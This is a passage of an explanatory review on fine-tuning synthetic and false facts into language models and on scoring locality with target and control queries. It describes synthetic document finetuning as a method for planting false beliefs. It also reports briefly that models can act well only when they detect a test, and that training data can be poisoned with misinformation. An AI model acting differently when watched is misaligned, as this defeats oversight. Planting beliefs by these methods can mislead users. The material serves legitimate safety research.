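# Injecting Synthetic Facts into Language Models by Fine-Tuning: What Target and Control Queries Show About Whether Learning Stays Local

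## What does it mean to inject a fact, and what would it mean for it to stay local?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. It learns both grammar and facts from training on a very large amount of writing, so it can answer "What is the capital of France?" without looking anything up. Injecting a fact means adding one after this initial training, usually by fine-tuning, which is a shorter round of training on text that states the fact. The learning is local if it changes the answers that the new fact should change and no others.

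The evidence on whether fine-tuning can keep an injected fact local is mixed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that answers to related questions about the real world changed little. Experiments that teach other facts or ask other questions have found substantial losses. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure.

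### Where a model keeps a fact

A trained model stores whatever it retains from its training text in its weights, the several billion numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of facts. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), even a model's builders usually cannot tell which pieces of information it has retained, or where.

*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that factual associations sit mainly in the network's feed-forward layers. These layers work roughly like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input activates certain weights, and these push the output towards a particular answer. No single weight holds a single fact. The model has far more to record than it has weights, so the records overlap, which is known as superposition. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) summarises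 work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who estimate that a model can store roughly two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with four billion weights could store about one gigabyte of knowledge in total.

Fine-tuning changes these same weights. The training program feeds the model a sentence, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the sentence more probable. The basic procedure doesn't limit these changes to weights reserved for the new fact. A weight that changes as the model learns about an invented drug may also help produce the name of a real one. Side effects are therefore always possible, and their size has to be measured by experiment.

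Fine-tuning a model on new facts can cause a large drop in its accuracy on other facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 16,000 questions, half with answers the model could already give and half with answers it could not. They held out a separate set of well-known facts for testing. In the model they report most fully, accuracy on that set reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When they left the unfamiliar facts out of the training, accuracy on the same set ended at 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

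Facts do not share all their weights either. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched four models for small sets of components that matter for one fact in one question format. In a typical case, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its own question by between 29% and 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts in the same format, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8%. A fact that relies this heavily on its own components might in principle change without affecting related facts, but ordinary fine-tuning does not confine its changes to those components.

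### One fact and two ways of asking for it

Each fact in these experiments has a cue, a relation and an answer. A question contains the cue, and the model should return the answer. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, the cue is Blue Striped Axzazari, an invented disease, the relation is "has as its cure", and the answer is Hoibalbali, an invented drug. Training sentences state the fact in ordinary prose, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali".

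After training, an experimenter can ask for the fact openly: "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" Producing the name is generation. Or the experimenter can supply a proposed answer and ask whether it is correct, which is verification. Davidson and colleagues define the generation score as the average probability that the model gives the right answer when it has only the cue and the relation. Verification needs two parts, because a model that agrees with everything would otherwise get full marks. If α is the share of proposals that are wrong, the score is

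(1 − α) × P(accept a right answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer).

They set α to one half, so a model that agrees with every statement scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The choice of wrong answer also matters, because a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London".

Elhelo and colleagues have evidence that the two tests do not measure the same stored item. They followed individual facts through the saved training stages of a seven-billion-weight model and looked for cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was generally competent in another. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact had not appeared in the second format when expected. Davidson and colleagues see a similar gap in fine-tuning, where models can verify a fact before they can generate it. A claim that a model "has learned" a fact, or that the learning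 stayed local, is therefore incomplete unless it names the test. For example, a model might never volunteer Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria but still answer yes when someone suggests it.

### Synthetic, false and new facts

The Hoibalbali fact is synthetic, meaning that it describes invented entities and was written so that it could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Researchers also inject two other kinds of statement, and results for one kind may not hold for another.

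A false fact is an untrue statement about real things. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents according to which cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. Here the training has to work against what the model already holds, and the difficulty depends on prior plausibility, meaning how likely the model found the statement beforehand. Their false facts range from political events dated after the model's training data ends, which nothing in the model contradicts, to an inverse cube law of gravity. Claims that clashed with basic knowledge of the world went in less securely and gave way more easily when challenged. (Slocum and colleagues call all of these "synthetic facts", so the term needs some care when one compares papers.)

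New facts are true but more recent than the model. Models go out of date as soon as their training stops, and retraining from scratch is very expensive, so there is steady interest in updating existing models. *PASTA* (2026), a method for teaching a model the contents of news articles, raised accuracy on previously unknown facts from 0.02 to as much as 0.82. It is hard to establish what a model had learned before fine-tuning, because it may fail on a fact that is obscure rather than new. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ran into this problem. Its model answered none of 324 questions about drug approvals from 2024 to 2026, against 53% for household drugs, which seemed to reflect a cutoff date. But it also failed on every Rocket Lab mission in the test, 14 from before 2024 and 35 from after, because the missions were obscure. The paper therefore claimed only that the facts were absent from the model,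 and checked this separately in each subject area.

Synthetic facts avoid this problem. The model's score on generating "Hoibalbali" starts at practically zero, and the experimenter knows exactly how many sentences about it the model was trained on. Neither is true of real facts. Davidson and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate how often a fact occurs in a modern training corpus, even with the whole corpus in hand. But a model may still be able to guess the answer to a question about a fictional event. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, had a strong model attempt each of their 7,500 generated questions without the supporting text. After they removed duplicates and the questions it could answer, 3,036 remained.

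An odd name also makes leaks from the injected fact easier to trace. If "Hoibalbali" appears in an answer about malaria, it almost certainly came from the injection, whereas the source of a misplaced "450 °F" would be much harder to identify.

But a synthetic fact doesn't conflict with what the model already knows, so an experiment that uses one gives little idea of what else would change if a real belief were overwritten. A synthetic fact also has few implications. No real treatment guideline or hospital budget depends on Blue Striped Axzazari, whereas a change to the law of gravity ought to alter answers throughout physics. Some experiments fall between these two cases. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The metal is new to the model, but its behaviour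 contradicts what the model has learned about metals.

### Three ways to miss

Some of the questions one could ask a model have right answers that depend on the injected fact. Training was local if the model now answers those questions as the fact requires and answers all others as it did before. Training can fall short of this in three ways.

Intrusion occurs when an injected answer or theme appears in reply to an unrelated question. For example, someone asks for the cure for malaria and the model answers "Hoibalbali". Slocum and colleagues found that, without two precautions in the training data, their models were too prone to bring up an implanted false fact in reply to unrelated queries.

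Collateral damage is the loss or distortion of knowledge the model had before. Suppose the model named artemisinin as a malaria drug before the injection and names an antibiotic after it. Searching the model's replies for the injected name, Hoibalbali, would miss this damage because the wrong answer doesn't contain that name. In a similar example from Kaplan and colleagues, a model learns that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece and then makes mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

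Averages can hide this kind of loss. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models further on recent web pages and found that most of them improved even on questions about older events. One of them, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the older true-or-false questions, but from right to wrong on 9.3%. However, a wrong answer does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model one after another, and the model later failed every question about some of the early ones. The sentences stating those facts still kept a median of 69% of the increase in probability they had gained when the model first learned them.

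Missing propagation means that a fact fails to reach questions whose answers logically depend on it. The model names Hoibalbali as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, but when asked which disease Hoibalbali cures, it cannot answer. A person would treat these as the same piece of information, but Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a language model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". Such reversals are one of two standard cases in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of methods for altering single facts. The other case combines the new fact with an old one. For example, after an edit that changes the President of the USA, the model should also give the new President's party.

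Specialists in knowledge editing use different categories. *CaseEdit* (2025) lists their four usual measures: reliability (the edit worked), generalization (it holds when the question is reworded), locality (unrelated answers stay the same) and portability (the fact works in further reasoning). "Locality" in this narrower sense covers only intrusion and collateral damage. A model could score perfectly on it even if it could use the injected fact to answer only one form of question.

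### Who needs to know

People who keep models up to date need to prevent all three failures. A medical assistant trained on a newly approved drug should recommend it for the right disease, keep recommending older drugs for the diseases they treat, and recognise the new name on a prescription. Repeated updates make this harder, because each one can make the model forget earlier ones. In the twenty-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the final model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when the training for each fact repeated one statement, and 46% when the training used varied examples.

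Safety researchers inject falsehoods on purpose. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explain in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only for the test, and that one remedy is to train it to believe no test is going on. Researchers also build "model organisms", models with a deliberately implanted belief or flaw, to study how they act and whether an audit would catch them. Such a study is much less useful if the training has also changed other things about the model. But these researchers do not always want strict locality. Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that their models could recite an implanted fact and then ignore it during the actual test. They dropped the precautions that Slocum and colleagues had used against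 intrusion so that the fact would come up more readily.

Some of the web text that models train on is false, and occasionally someone has planted it deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Police had actually taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 contained a claim that arsonists had been arrested, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that did not mention arson.

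## How are synthetic facts written and trained into a model?

The bushfire experiment used posts written by people. No such text exists for a synthetic fact, so researchers have to produce it, and they have another language model write most of it. They then decide how much of this text to train on, what form it should take and how strongly each example should change the weights. Practice varies widely, and researchers may use ten short sentences or 40,000 documents for a single fact.

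### From a category to ten sentences

Davidson and colleagues chose six categories that matter in public debate: politics, religion, science, medicine, society and societal bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly all the material in four steps.

The researchers first asked a model to propose relations for each category, such as "a drug cures a disease" for medicine. The prompt told the model to reason about each proposal and check its direction, because a disease does not cure a drug. They repeated the request 25 times per category, each time listing earlier proposals that the model was not allowed to repeat.

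Gemini then generated four real and four imaginary pairs of names for each relation. Artemisinin and malaria could be a real pair, and Hoibalbali and Blue Striped Axzazari are an imaginary one. In the third step, it wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each relation, with gaps for the two names. Either kind of pair can fill the gaps, so a training sentence about Hoibalbali reads like ordinary medical prose apart from the invented names. Last, it wrote ten questions that someone who had read the sentences could answer.

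The same invented name could still appear in two facts, say as a drug in one and a political party in another, which would give the model conflicting training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, removed such overlaps across all six categories, substituting new names where necessary. The researchers used a simple text search to confirm that no overlap remained, and they checked samples of the facts, sentences and questions by hand.

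The dataset has 25 relations in each of six categories, which make 150 facts, and ten sentences for each fact, which make 1,500 sentences. Gemini produced four imaginary pairs per relation, so it seems that only one of the four went into the final set. The dataset is small enough to read in about an hour, assuming about ten words per sentence.

The models train only on these sentences and see no questions about the synthetic facts until the test, so a right answer means they can use what they learned from a statement to answer a question. The question can closely resemble the statement, though. Both of the sentences that Davidson and colleagues quote for the Hoibalbali fact name the disease before the drug, and the question "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" likewise gives the disease and asks for the drug. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often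 fail to infer "B is A", so the reverse question would probably be much harder.

### Training on 1,500 sentences

Davidson and colleagues trained two sizes of each of four open model families: Gemma 3 from Google, Llama 3.2 from Meta, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Qwen 3 from Alibaba. All eight models had already gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without it, a model might fail a test because it could not handle the question, regardless of what it had learned about the drug. The fine-tuning adjusted all of each model's weights, whereas many other studies use LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

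An instruction-tuned model takes text formatted as a conversation, with markers that show who is speaking. The researchers put each training sentence in a user message and left out the assistant's reply. In effect, the model learned to predict what a user would say, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari.

Davidson and colleagues chose this arrangement after two others failed. Training on plain sentences without conversation markers badly damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. In the other attempt, the user asked how the two names were related, and the model learned to reply with the training sentence. This also gave poor results, which they do not explain. One possible reason is that the question already contains both names, so the model can copy them into its reply and the training does little to strengthen the link from the disease to the drug.

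Much then depends on two settings. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights, and the batch size is the number of sentences that the training program averages over before it makes a change. The researchers searched learning rates from 0.5 to 10 millionths and batch sizes from 4 to 64, separately for each model. They did this for three phases: acquisition, in which the model first learns a fact; updating, which replaces the fact's answer; and continued training on unrelated facts. These are the values they settled on, with learning rates in millionths:

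| Model | Batch size (all phases) | Rate for acquisition | Rate for updating | Rate for continued training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 16 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 16 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
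| Qwen 3 14B | 16 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The best training settings differed sharply between models. For acquisition, the best learning rate for Qwen 3 14B was three and a half times that for Llama 3.2 11B. One pass through 1,500 sentences updates the weights 47 times at Gemma 3 4B's batch size and 188 times at Phi-4 Mini's. Even when two models were the same size or from the same family, settings that worked well for one did not always work well for the other. Small batches and many steps generally worked better than large batches and few steps.

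Davidson and colleagues suspect that the models' original training explains part of this. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of very varied text, which might make it more tolerant of large changes. The Phi-4 models were trained on a lot of synthetic text and might be more fragile. The chosen values only partly support this. Phi-4 Mini needed the smallest batches, but the larger Phi-4 used a learning rate of 5 millionths, and only the two Qwen models used higher rates.

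The search for settings also affects how to read the locality results. As the researchers lowered learning rates and batch sizes, they tracked how often the models gave valid answers and how well they did on control queries. They chose the reduced rates for updating and continued training because these rates kept both measures high. They report that control accuracy hardly changed, but they had chosen the settings partly to keep it from changing. Knowing that such settings exist for all eight models is still useful, but a team that fine-tunes with a default learning rate has no particular reason to expect the same result.

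### Documents from an invented world

Safety researchers often use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to implant false facts. They generate documents one would expect to find if the fact were true, rather than just rewording the fact several times. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* and test it on false facts of varying plausibility.

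The process starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the claim holds. In the world where cakes are baked at 450 °F, for example, good bakers also put frozen butter in the batter. For each key fact drawn from the description, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it online, which for cakes could include recipe blogs and catering manuals. The model turns each kind into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea. It then critiques and rewrites every document.

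Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a very large difference. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted the world they were meant to describe. After they fixed the bug, rewriting still helped, but less.

The bug at least suggests that contradictions within the training text make the facts harder to implant. Realism seems to matter less. Models rated the rewritten documents as more consistent with the universe context than the originals but less realistic, and the rewritten documents still implanted the facts better. The researchers also compared a million tokens of rewritten documents with a million tokens of the universe context rephrased many times. The two kinds of text worked about equally well on the strictest test, in which the model saw both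 the true and the false account and had to reason about which was right. Much of the effect may therefore come from describing the false world repeatedly and consistently, whatever the type of document.

A typical training set contains 40,000 documents, and the model trains on it once. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For open models, the researchers mostly used LoRA, although training all the weights worked better when they tried it on Llama 3.3 70B.

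Where the text appeared in the conversation mattered, as it did in the experiments with short sentences. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains a model only on the assistant's replies, so for the GPT models each document had to be a reply to a fixed tag from the user. Training on documents as replies implanted the false facts more strongly but did more damage. This is probably why GPT-4o-mini's scores on general tests dropped a lot, while those of Haiku and Llama hardly changed.

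### Ten sentences against 40,000 documents

The sentence "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali" is perhaps 20 tokens long, because the tokenizer splits invented names into fragments. Ten such sentences make about 200 tokens. Training repeats them until the model has learned the fact or reaches a maximum number of epochs, which are complete passes through the data. Ten epochs would total about 2,000 tokens, or 100 statements of the fact.

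For SDF, assume that a document runs to about 500 tokens, a little under a page. Then 40,000 documents contain 20 million tokens, and

20,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10,000.

On these assumptions, a claim implanted by SDF gets 10,000 times as much text as the Hoibalbali fact. The lengths and the number of epochs are guesses, but halving or doubling any one of them still leaves the ratio in the thousands. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since one universe context can include several key facts. For example, the 40,000 documents about the cake world cover both its oven temperature and its frozen butter.

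The two methods also have different goals. To pass the test for the Hoibalbali fact, a model has to do little more than state the fact. Wang and colleagues want a model to behave in line with a false claim across a wide range of situations. SDF often implants what Slocum and colleagues consider genuine belief, but not always. The researchers used between 10,000 and 80,000 documents and found that more documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried, so 40,000 is not a threshold.

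Side effects may depend more on the total amount of training than on the amount per fact, and the gap in total training is smaller. If one run teaches all 150 synthetic facts for ten epochs, the model processes about 300,000 tokens, while a single SDF claim takes 20 million, still 67 times as many. A model that shows no side effects after the smaller amount of training could still show them after the larger amount.

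The two methods also use different kinds of text. The smaller method relies on repeating short sentences that state a fact outright, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge are cleaner and denser than anything a model would normally learn from. SDF relies on variety, spreading the fact through long documents that are mostly about something else.

### Questions, articles and translations

Whether a model learns new facts can depend on the form of the training text. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, which was after the model's training data ended. After 40 epochs, the model correctly answered 11% of questions on the articles, such as what heat index a town in the Philippines had recorded on a certain day.

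To find out why, they fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts. Some facts were about real but obscure people, species and companies, and others were about fictional counterparts. For example, they invented a relative from the Aldabra Atoll for a real comb jelly from the Red Sea. They wrote the facts in pairs that could not both be true (a referee had issued 317 yellow cards in his career, or 305) and picked one of each pair at random for training. They trained on about 10,000 characters of text per fact, in whichever format they were testing, for 100 epochs. This comes to roughly 250,000 tokens per fact, well above the amount used for Hoibalbali and well below the amount used in SDF.

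Training on question-and-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning problems. Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst formats. This is partly because many of the tests were questions, and models generally did better on tests that resembled their training data. But models trained on questions and answers also beat models trained on articles at filling gaps in Wikipedia-style articles, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact that appeared in the middle of a long training text.

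Numbers were harder to teach than categories, especially from articles. The wrong answers nearly always had the right order of magnitude. For example, the model might say that a campaign with 578 donors had 912. The researchers have no convincing explanation for this, but it limits what one can conclude from facts like the Hoibalbali one, where the answer is a name. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion.

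Whether the entity was real or fictional made little difference, which supports using synthetic facts as a substitute for obscure real ones. This result does not extend to false facts about familiar things, because Zhao and colleagues avoided facts that conflicted with common knowledge.

In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the training task. They took 126 facts from seven events of 2024, including the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime, and turned each into four tasks: answering a question, filling in a blank, translating the sentence from French into English, and converting it into JSON, a format for structured data. They trained a separate copy of each model on each task and tested all the copies with reworded questions. Before training, most models had scored between 5% and 10%.

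On average, models answered 48% of the test questions correctly after training on questions, 32% after blanks, 20% after JSON and 17% after translation. In their abstract, Jan and colleagues give the 48% for questions and blanks together, but in their results they give it for questions alone, and the scores they list for five individual models average 53%. Both averages are far above the 17% for translation. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, accuracy after question training rose from 38% at 1.5 billion weights to 72% at 72 billion, and it remained much lower after translation training.

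Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to comprehension, which they say a question requires and a translation does not. A simpler explanation is that a translation exercise supplies the whole fact in French, so the model can produce the right English sentence without having stored anything. A question's prompt leaves out the answer, so the model has to produce it from its weights. The failed format in which the user supplied both "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" had the same weakness as translation. Question training must also benefit from resembling the test, but fill-in-the-blank exercises resemble it less and still beat translation by 15 points.

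If this is right, plain statements are a better format than the results for Wikipedia articles suggest. To predict the last word of "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", the model has to produce the drug's name given the disease, which is very close to filling in a blank. The sentence is also only eight words long, with no other text to obscure the fact. Question-and-answer training might teach the fact even faster, but the experimenter would then be testing the models on a format they had been trained on.

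### Whole fictional events

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their Fictional Q&A dataset around invented events instead of isolated facts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 100 short premises, each set around a given year and based on a few random words. The prompt excluded time travel, space travel and quantum entanglement to avoid science fiction. The model expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes, then used the sheet to write 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. The questions came last, and each had to have a clear answer in one of the documents.

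This is probably closer than ten bare sentences to how a model encounters a minor news story. The training was closer too, because on average only 5% of each batch was fiction and the rest was ordinary web text. When the researchers raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, the models memorized the documents and at no point got better at predicting related documents they had not seen.

Training on the fact sheets improved accuracy on the questions least, even though the sheets stated the facts more plainly than any of the documents and the models nearly memorised them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were 66 fact sheets and about 1,000 documents, so the models saw each sheet far more often than each document. Still, the result supports writing each fact in several ways.

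Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a further problem when they left a third of the events out of training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these events rose almost as much as on questions about the events in the training set. Some of the apparent learning must have come from the general style of the fiction or from unintended overlap between the events. An invented name largely removes this problem when the model has to generate the answer, because familiarity with the style would not lead it to write "Hoibalbali". It may help less in verification, where the question already contains the name and a model could answer correctly just by recognizing it.

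## What do target and control queries measure, and what can they miss?

After every epoch of training, Davidson and colleagues put eight queries about each fact to the model. The target queries test whether it has learned the fact, and the control queries test whether the fact has spread to related questions where it would be wrong. For example, the queries propose "Hoibalbali" as a cure for real diseases as well as for Blue Striped Axzazari, because a model that merely recognised the name might accept it as the cure for anything.

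### Eight queries for each fact

| Query | Number per fact | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation target | 1 | What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Hoibalbali |
| Generation control | 1 | What disease is cured by Penicillin? | Anything except the injected answer |
| Verification target | 2 | Cure for Blue Striped Axzazari: Hoibalbali | The proposal is correct |
| Verification control | 4 | Cure for malaria: Hoibalbali | The proposal is incorrect |

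In a verification query, the model receives a problem and a proposed answer, writes out some reasoning, and finishes with "True" or "False". For each problem and answer, the researchers ask once whether the answer is correct and once whether it is incorrect. For Hoibalbali and Blue Striped Axzazari, the right replies are "True" to the first question and "False" to the second. For Hoibalbali and malaria, they are reversed. The four verification controls use both questions for each of two real diseases.

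The second version helps detect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever a user suggests. A model that says "True" to everything will get one version right and the other wrong.

Davidson and colleagues use real diseases in the control queries so that the correct answer is clear. Hoibalbali does not cure malaria, but nobody can say whether it cures another imaginary disease.

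The main analyses use grades from a simple program. For generation, it checks whether the model's final answer contains the expected name, and for verification, it checks whether the model's "True" or "False" matches the right reply. The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, grade the same replies, and its grades were close to the program's.

The two graders could still differ on the generation control. Gemini's instructions were to mark a missing or unclear answer as wrong, even on a control query. Under that rule, the control score could fall because "Hoibalbali" was appearing in the wrong places, or just because the model had started to produce garbled text. Davidson and colleagues counted valid answers separately, which helps to distinguish these two causes.

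Asking eight queries about each of the 150 facts gives 1,200 queries per epoch, but only 150 of them are generation controls. If no injected answer appeared in any of those 150 replies, the true intrusion rate on such questions could still be as high as about 2% (the usual 95% limit for zero cases in n trials is roughly 3/n). For a single topic, which has only 25 facts, the limit rises to about 12%.

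### The formulas

The first section gave the two scores in words. In symbols, the generation score, which Davidson and colleagues call generative utility, is

U_G = average over facts of P(y = y* | x, r).

Here x is the cue (Blue Striped Axzazari), r is the relation ("has as its cure"), y is the model's answer, and y* is the right answer (Hoibalbali). P is the probability that the model gives the right answer. In practice the model answers each question once per epoch, so the score is the share of facts it gets right.

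Verification utility is

U_V = average over facts of [(1 − α) × P(1 | x, r, y*) + α × P(0 | x, r, ỹ)].

The 1 and 0 stand for the model's verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", and ỹ is a plausible wrong answer. If there are several wrong answers, the last term is an average over them. The share of wrong proposals, α, depends on the user and is low for one who is nearly always right.

The raw score can flatter a poor verifier. Suppose a model accepts 95% of right answers but rejects only 60% of wrong ones. If one proposal in ten is wrong, then

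U_V = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915.

That looks good, but a model that accepted every proposal without reading it would score 0.9. The researchers therefore define a corrected score,

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α),

which subtracts what a model could earn by always giving the more common verdict. In the example it leaves 0.015. If half of the proposals are wrong, the same model has a raw score of 0.775 and a corrected score of 0.275. Corrected scores for different values of α are not directly comparable, since a perfect verifier gets 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Davidson and colleagues report the raw score at α = 0.5, which they call balanced accuracy.

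### Four imaginary models

Suppose four models have been through the Hoibalbali training. The first has learned the fact properly. The second says "True" whatever the question. The third accepts Hoibalbali as a cure for every disease, and the fourth rejects every proposal. They would get these verification scores, in per cent:

| Model | Target | Control | Balanced accuracy (α = 0.5) | U_V if α = 0.1 |
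|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the fact properly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always says "True" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts Hoibalbali for every disease | 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The target score alone can't distinguish the first model from the third, which would recommend Hoibalbali to a malaria patient, and the control score alone can't distinguish it from the fourth, which has learned nothing. A model that had never seen the fact might well behave like the fourth, since nothing in its training would lead it to accept an unfamiliar drug. The control score may therefore already be high before fine-tuning, so the test is whether it stays high as the target score rises.

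Balanced accuracy singles out the first model here only because the scores are so extreme. A model that had fully learned the fact but accepted Hoibalbali for half of all diseases would score 100 on target queries and 50 on control queries. A model that had learned half of the facts and never over-applied them would score 50 and 100. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75, so one needs both scores to tell which model over-applies what it learned and is therefore much more dangerous to use.

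The model that always says "True" scores 50 and 50 only because of the second version of the question. If the researchers asked only whether an answer was correct, this model would score 100 and 0, the same as the model that accepts Hoibalbali for everything. They would then mistake its habit of agreeing for the spread of the injected fact.

The second version may confuse small models because they have to reply "True" when an answer is false. A model that knows the fact perfectly but always replies as if the question were "Is it correct?" would get every first version right and every second version wrong, so it would also score 50 on targets and 50 on controls. Distinguishing this confusion from blind agreement would require looking at the two versions separately.

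### What a perfect control score leaves open

The generation control accepts any answer except the injected one, without checking whether it is right. A model that switched from artemisinin to an antibiotic for malaria would still pass, as would one that gave an irrelevant answer. The control can therefore detect intrusion, where the injected answer appears in response to other queries, but not collateral damage to the model's other knowledge.

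The verification controls have the same limit. A model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria without any knowledge of malaria, as long as it associates Hoibalbali with something else or tends to reject unfamiliar names. Kaplan and colleagues measured the 15-point loss on well-known facts by scoring real answers to real questions. A model with that much damage could still answer all five of these controls correctly.

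The example for the generation control is also odd. Davidson and colleagues print the question as "What disease is cured by Penicillin?" and give "Hoibalbali" as the answer that would count as wrong. Hoibalbali is a drug, so a model asked for a disease would be unlikely to give that answer, and almost any model would pass.

This is most likely a slip in the example. In describing how they generated the data, the researchers mention questions whose answer is the last item in the triplet, which in (Hoibalbali, CureOfDisease, Blue Striped Axzazari) is the disease. Grading the penicillin question against "Blue Striped Axzazari" would be a reasonable check on whether the invented disease had become associated with real drugs. Asking for the cure for malaria and looking for "Hoibalbali" would also be reasonable. A steady generation control would mean almost nothing only if the grading program really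 looked for the drug's name in replies to the penicillin question.

The verification examples have a different gap, which is that their controls don't test wrong treatments for Blue Striped Axzazari. In the formula, ỹ is a wrong answer to the same question, which would suggest a control that proposes, say, aspirin for that disease. The printed controls instead keep Hoibalbali and change the disease. A fifth imaginary model that says yes to any treatment proposed for Blue Striped Axzazari and no to everything else would score 100 on both the targets and the controls, but it would also accept aspirin or bleach as a treatment for the disease.

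This also matters for updating. Davidson and colleagues replace a fact's answer and find that models accept both the old answer and the new one, which they call a multi-verse state. The natural interpretation is that the model still holds the old fact, though it may instead have come to accept any drug for that disease. Proposing a third drug that never appeared in training would show which explanation is right.

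The researchers could also overcome their reason for avoiding pairs of imaginary things by teaching a model two invented diseases, each with its own invented drug, and asking whether the first drug cures the second disease. The training text would not strictly rule this out, but it would make the expected answer much clearer than for a pair the model had never seen. This would probably be a harder test than asking about malaria, since the model's training included a great deal of text about malaria and almost none about either invented disease. The materials seem to exist already, because the pipeline produced four imaginary pairs for every relation.

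Davidson and colleagues tuned their training settings partly on control queries, so steady control scores cannot show that injection is local by default. The settings may also suit the real diseases and drugs in those queries better than others. The standard remedy would be to test on a second set of control queries, held back until the settings are fixed.

### Where control queries come from

Researchers in knowledge editing have used paired tests of this kind for years, and have repeatedly found damage that their own controls had missed.

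An early kind of control query tested each edit with one unrelated question. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this test on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They compared several editing methods, including their own, ROME, which makes a small calculated change to a single layer. The unedited model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and the edited models scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, depending on the method. Meng and colleagues point out that this test is not sensitive. The questions came from a huge range of possible facts, whereas damage is most likely among facts closely related to the edited one.

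They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with matching test prompts. One of the statements gives English as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. Three scores describe the result of an edit:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer (English) more probable than the old one (French).
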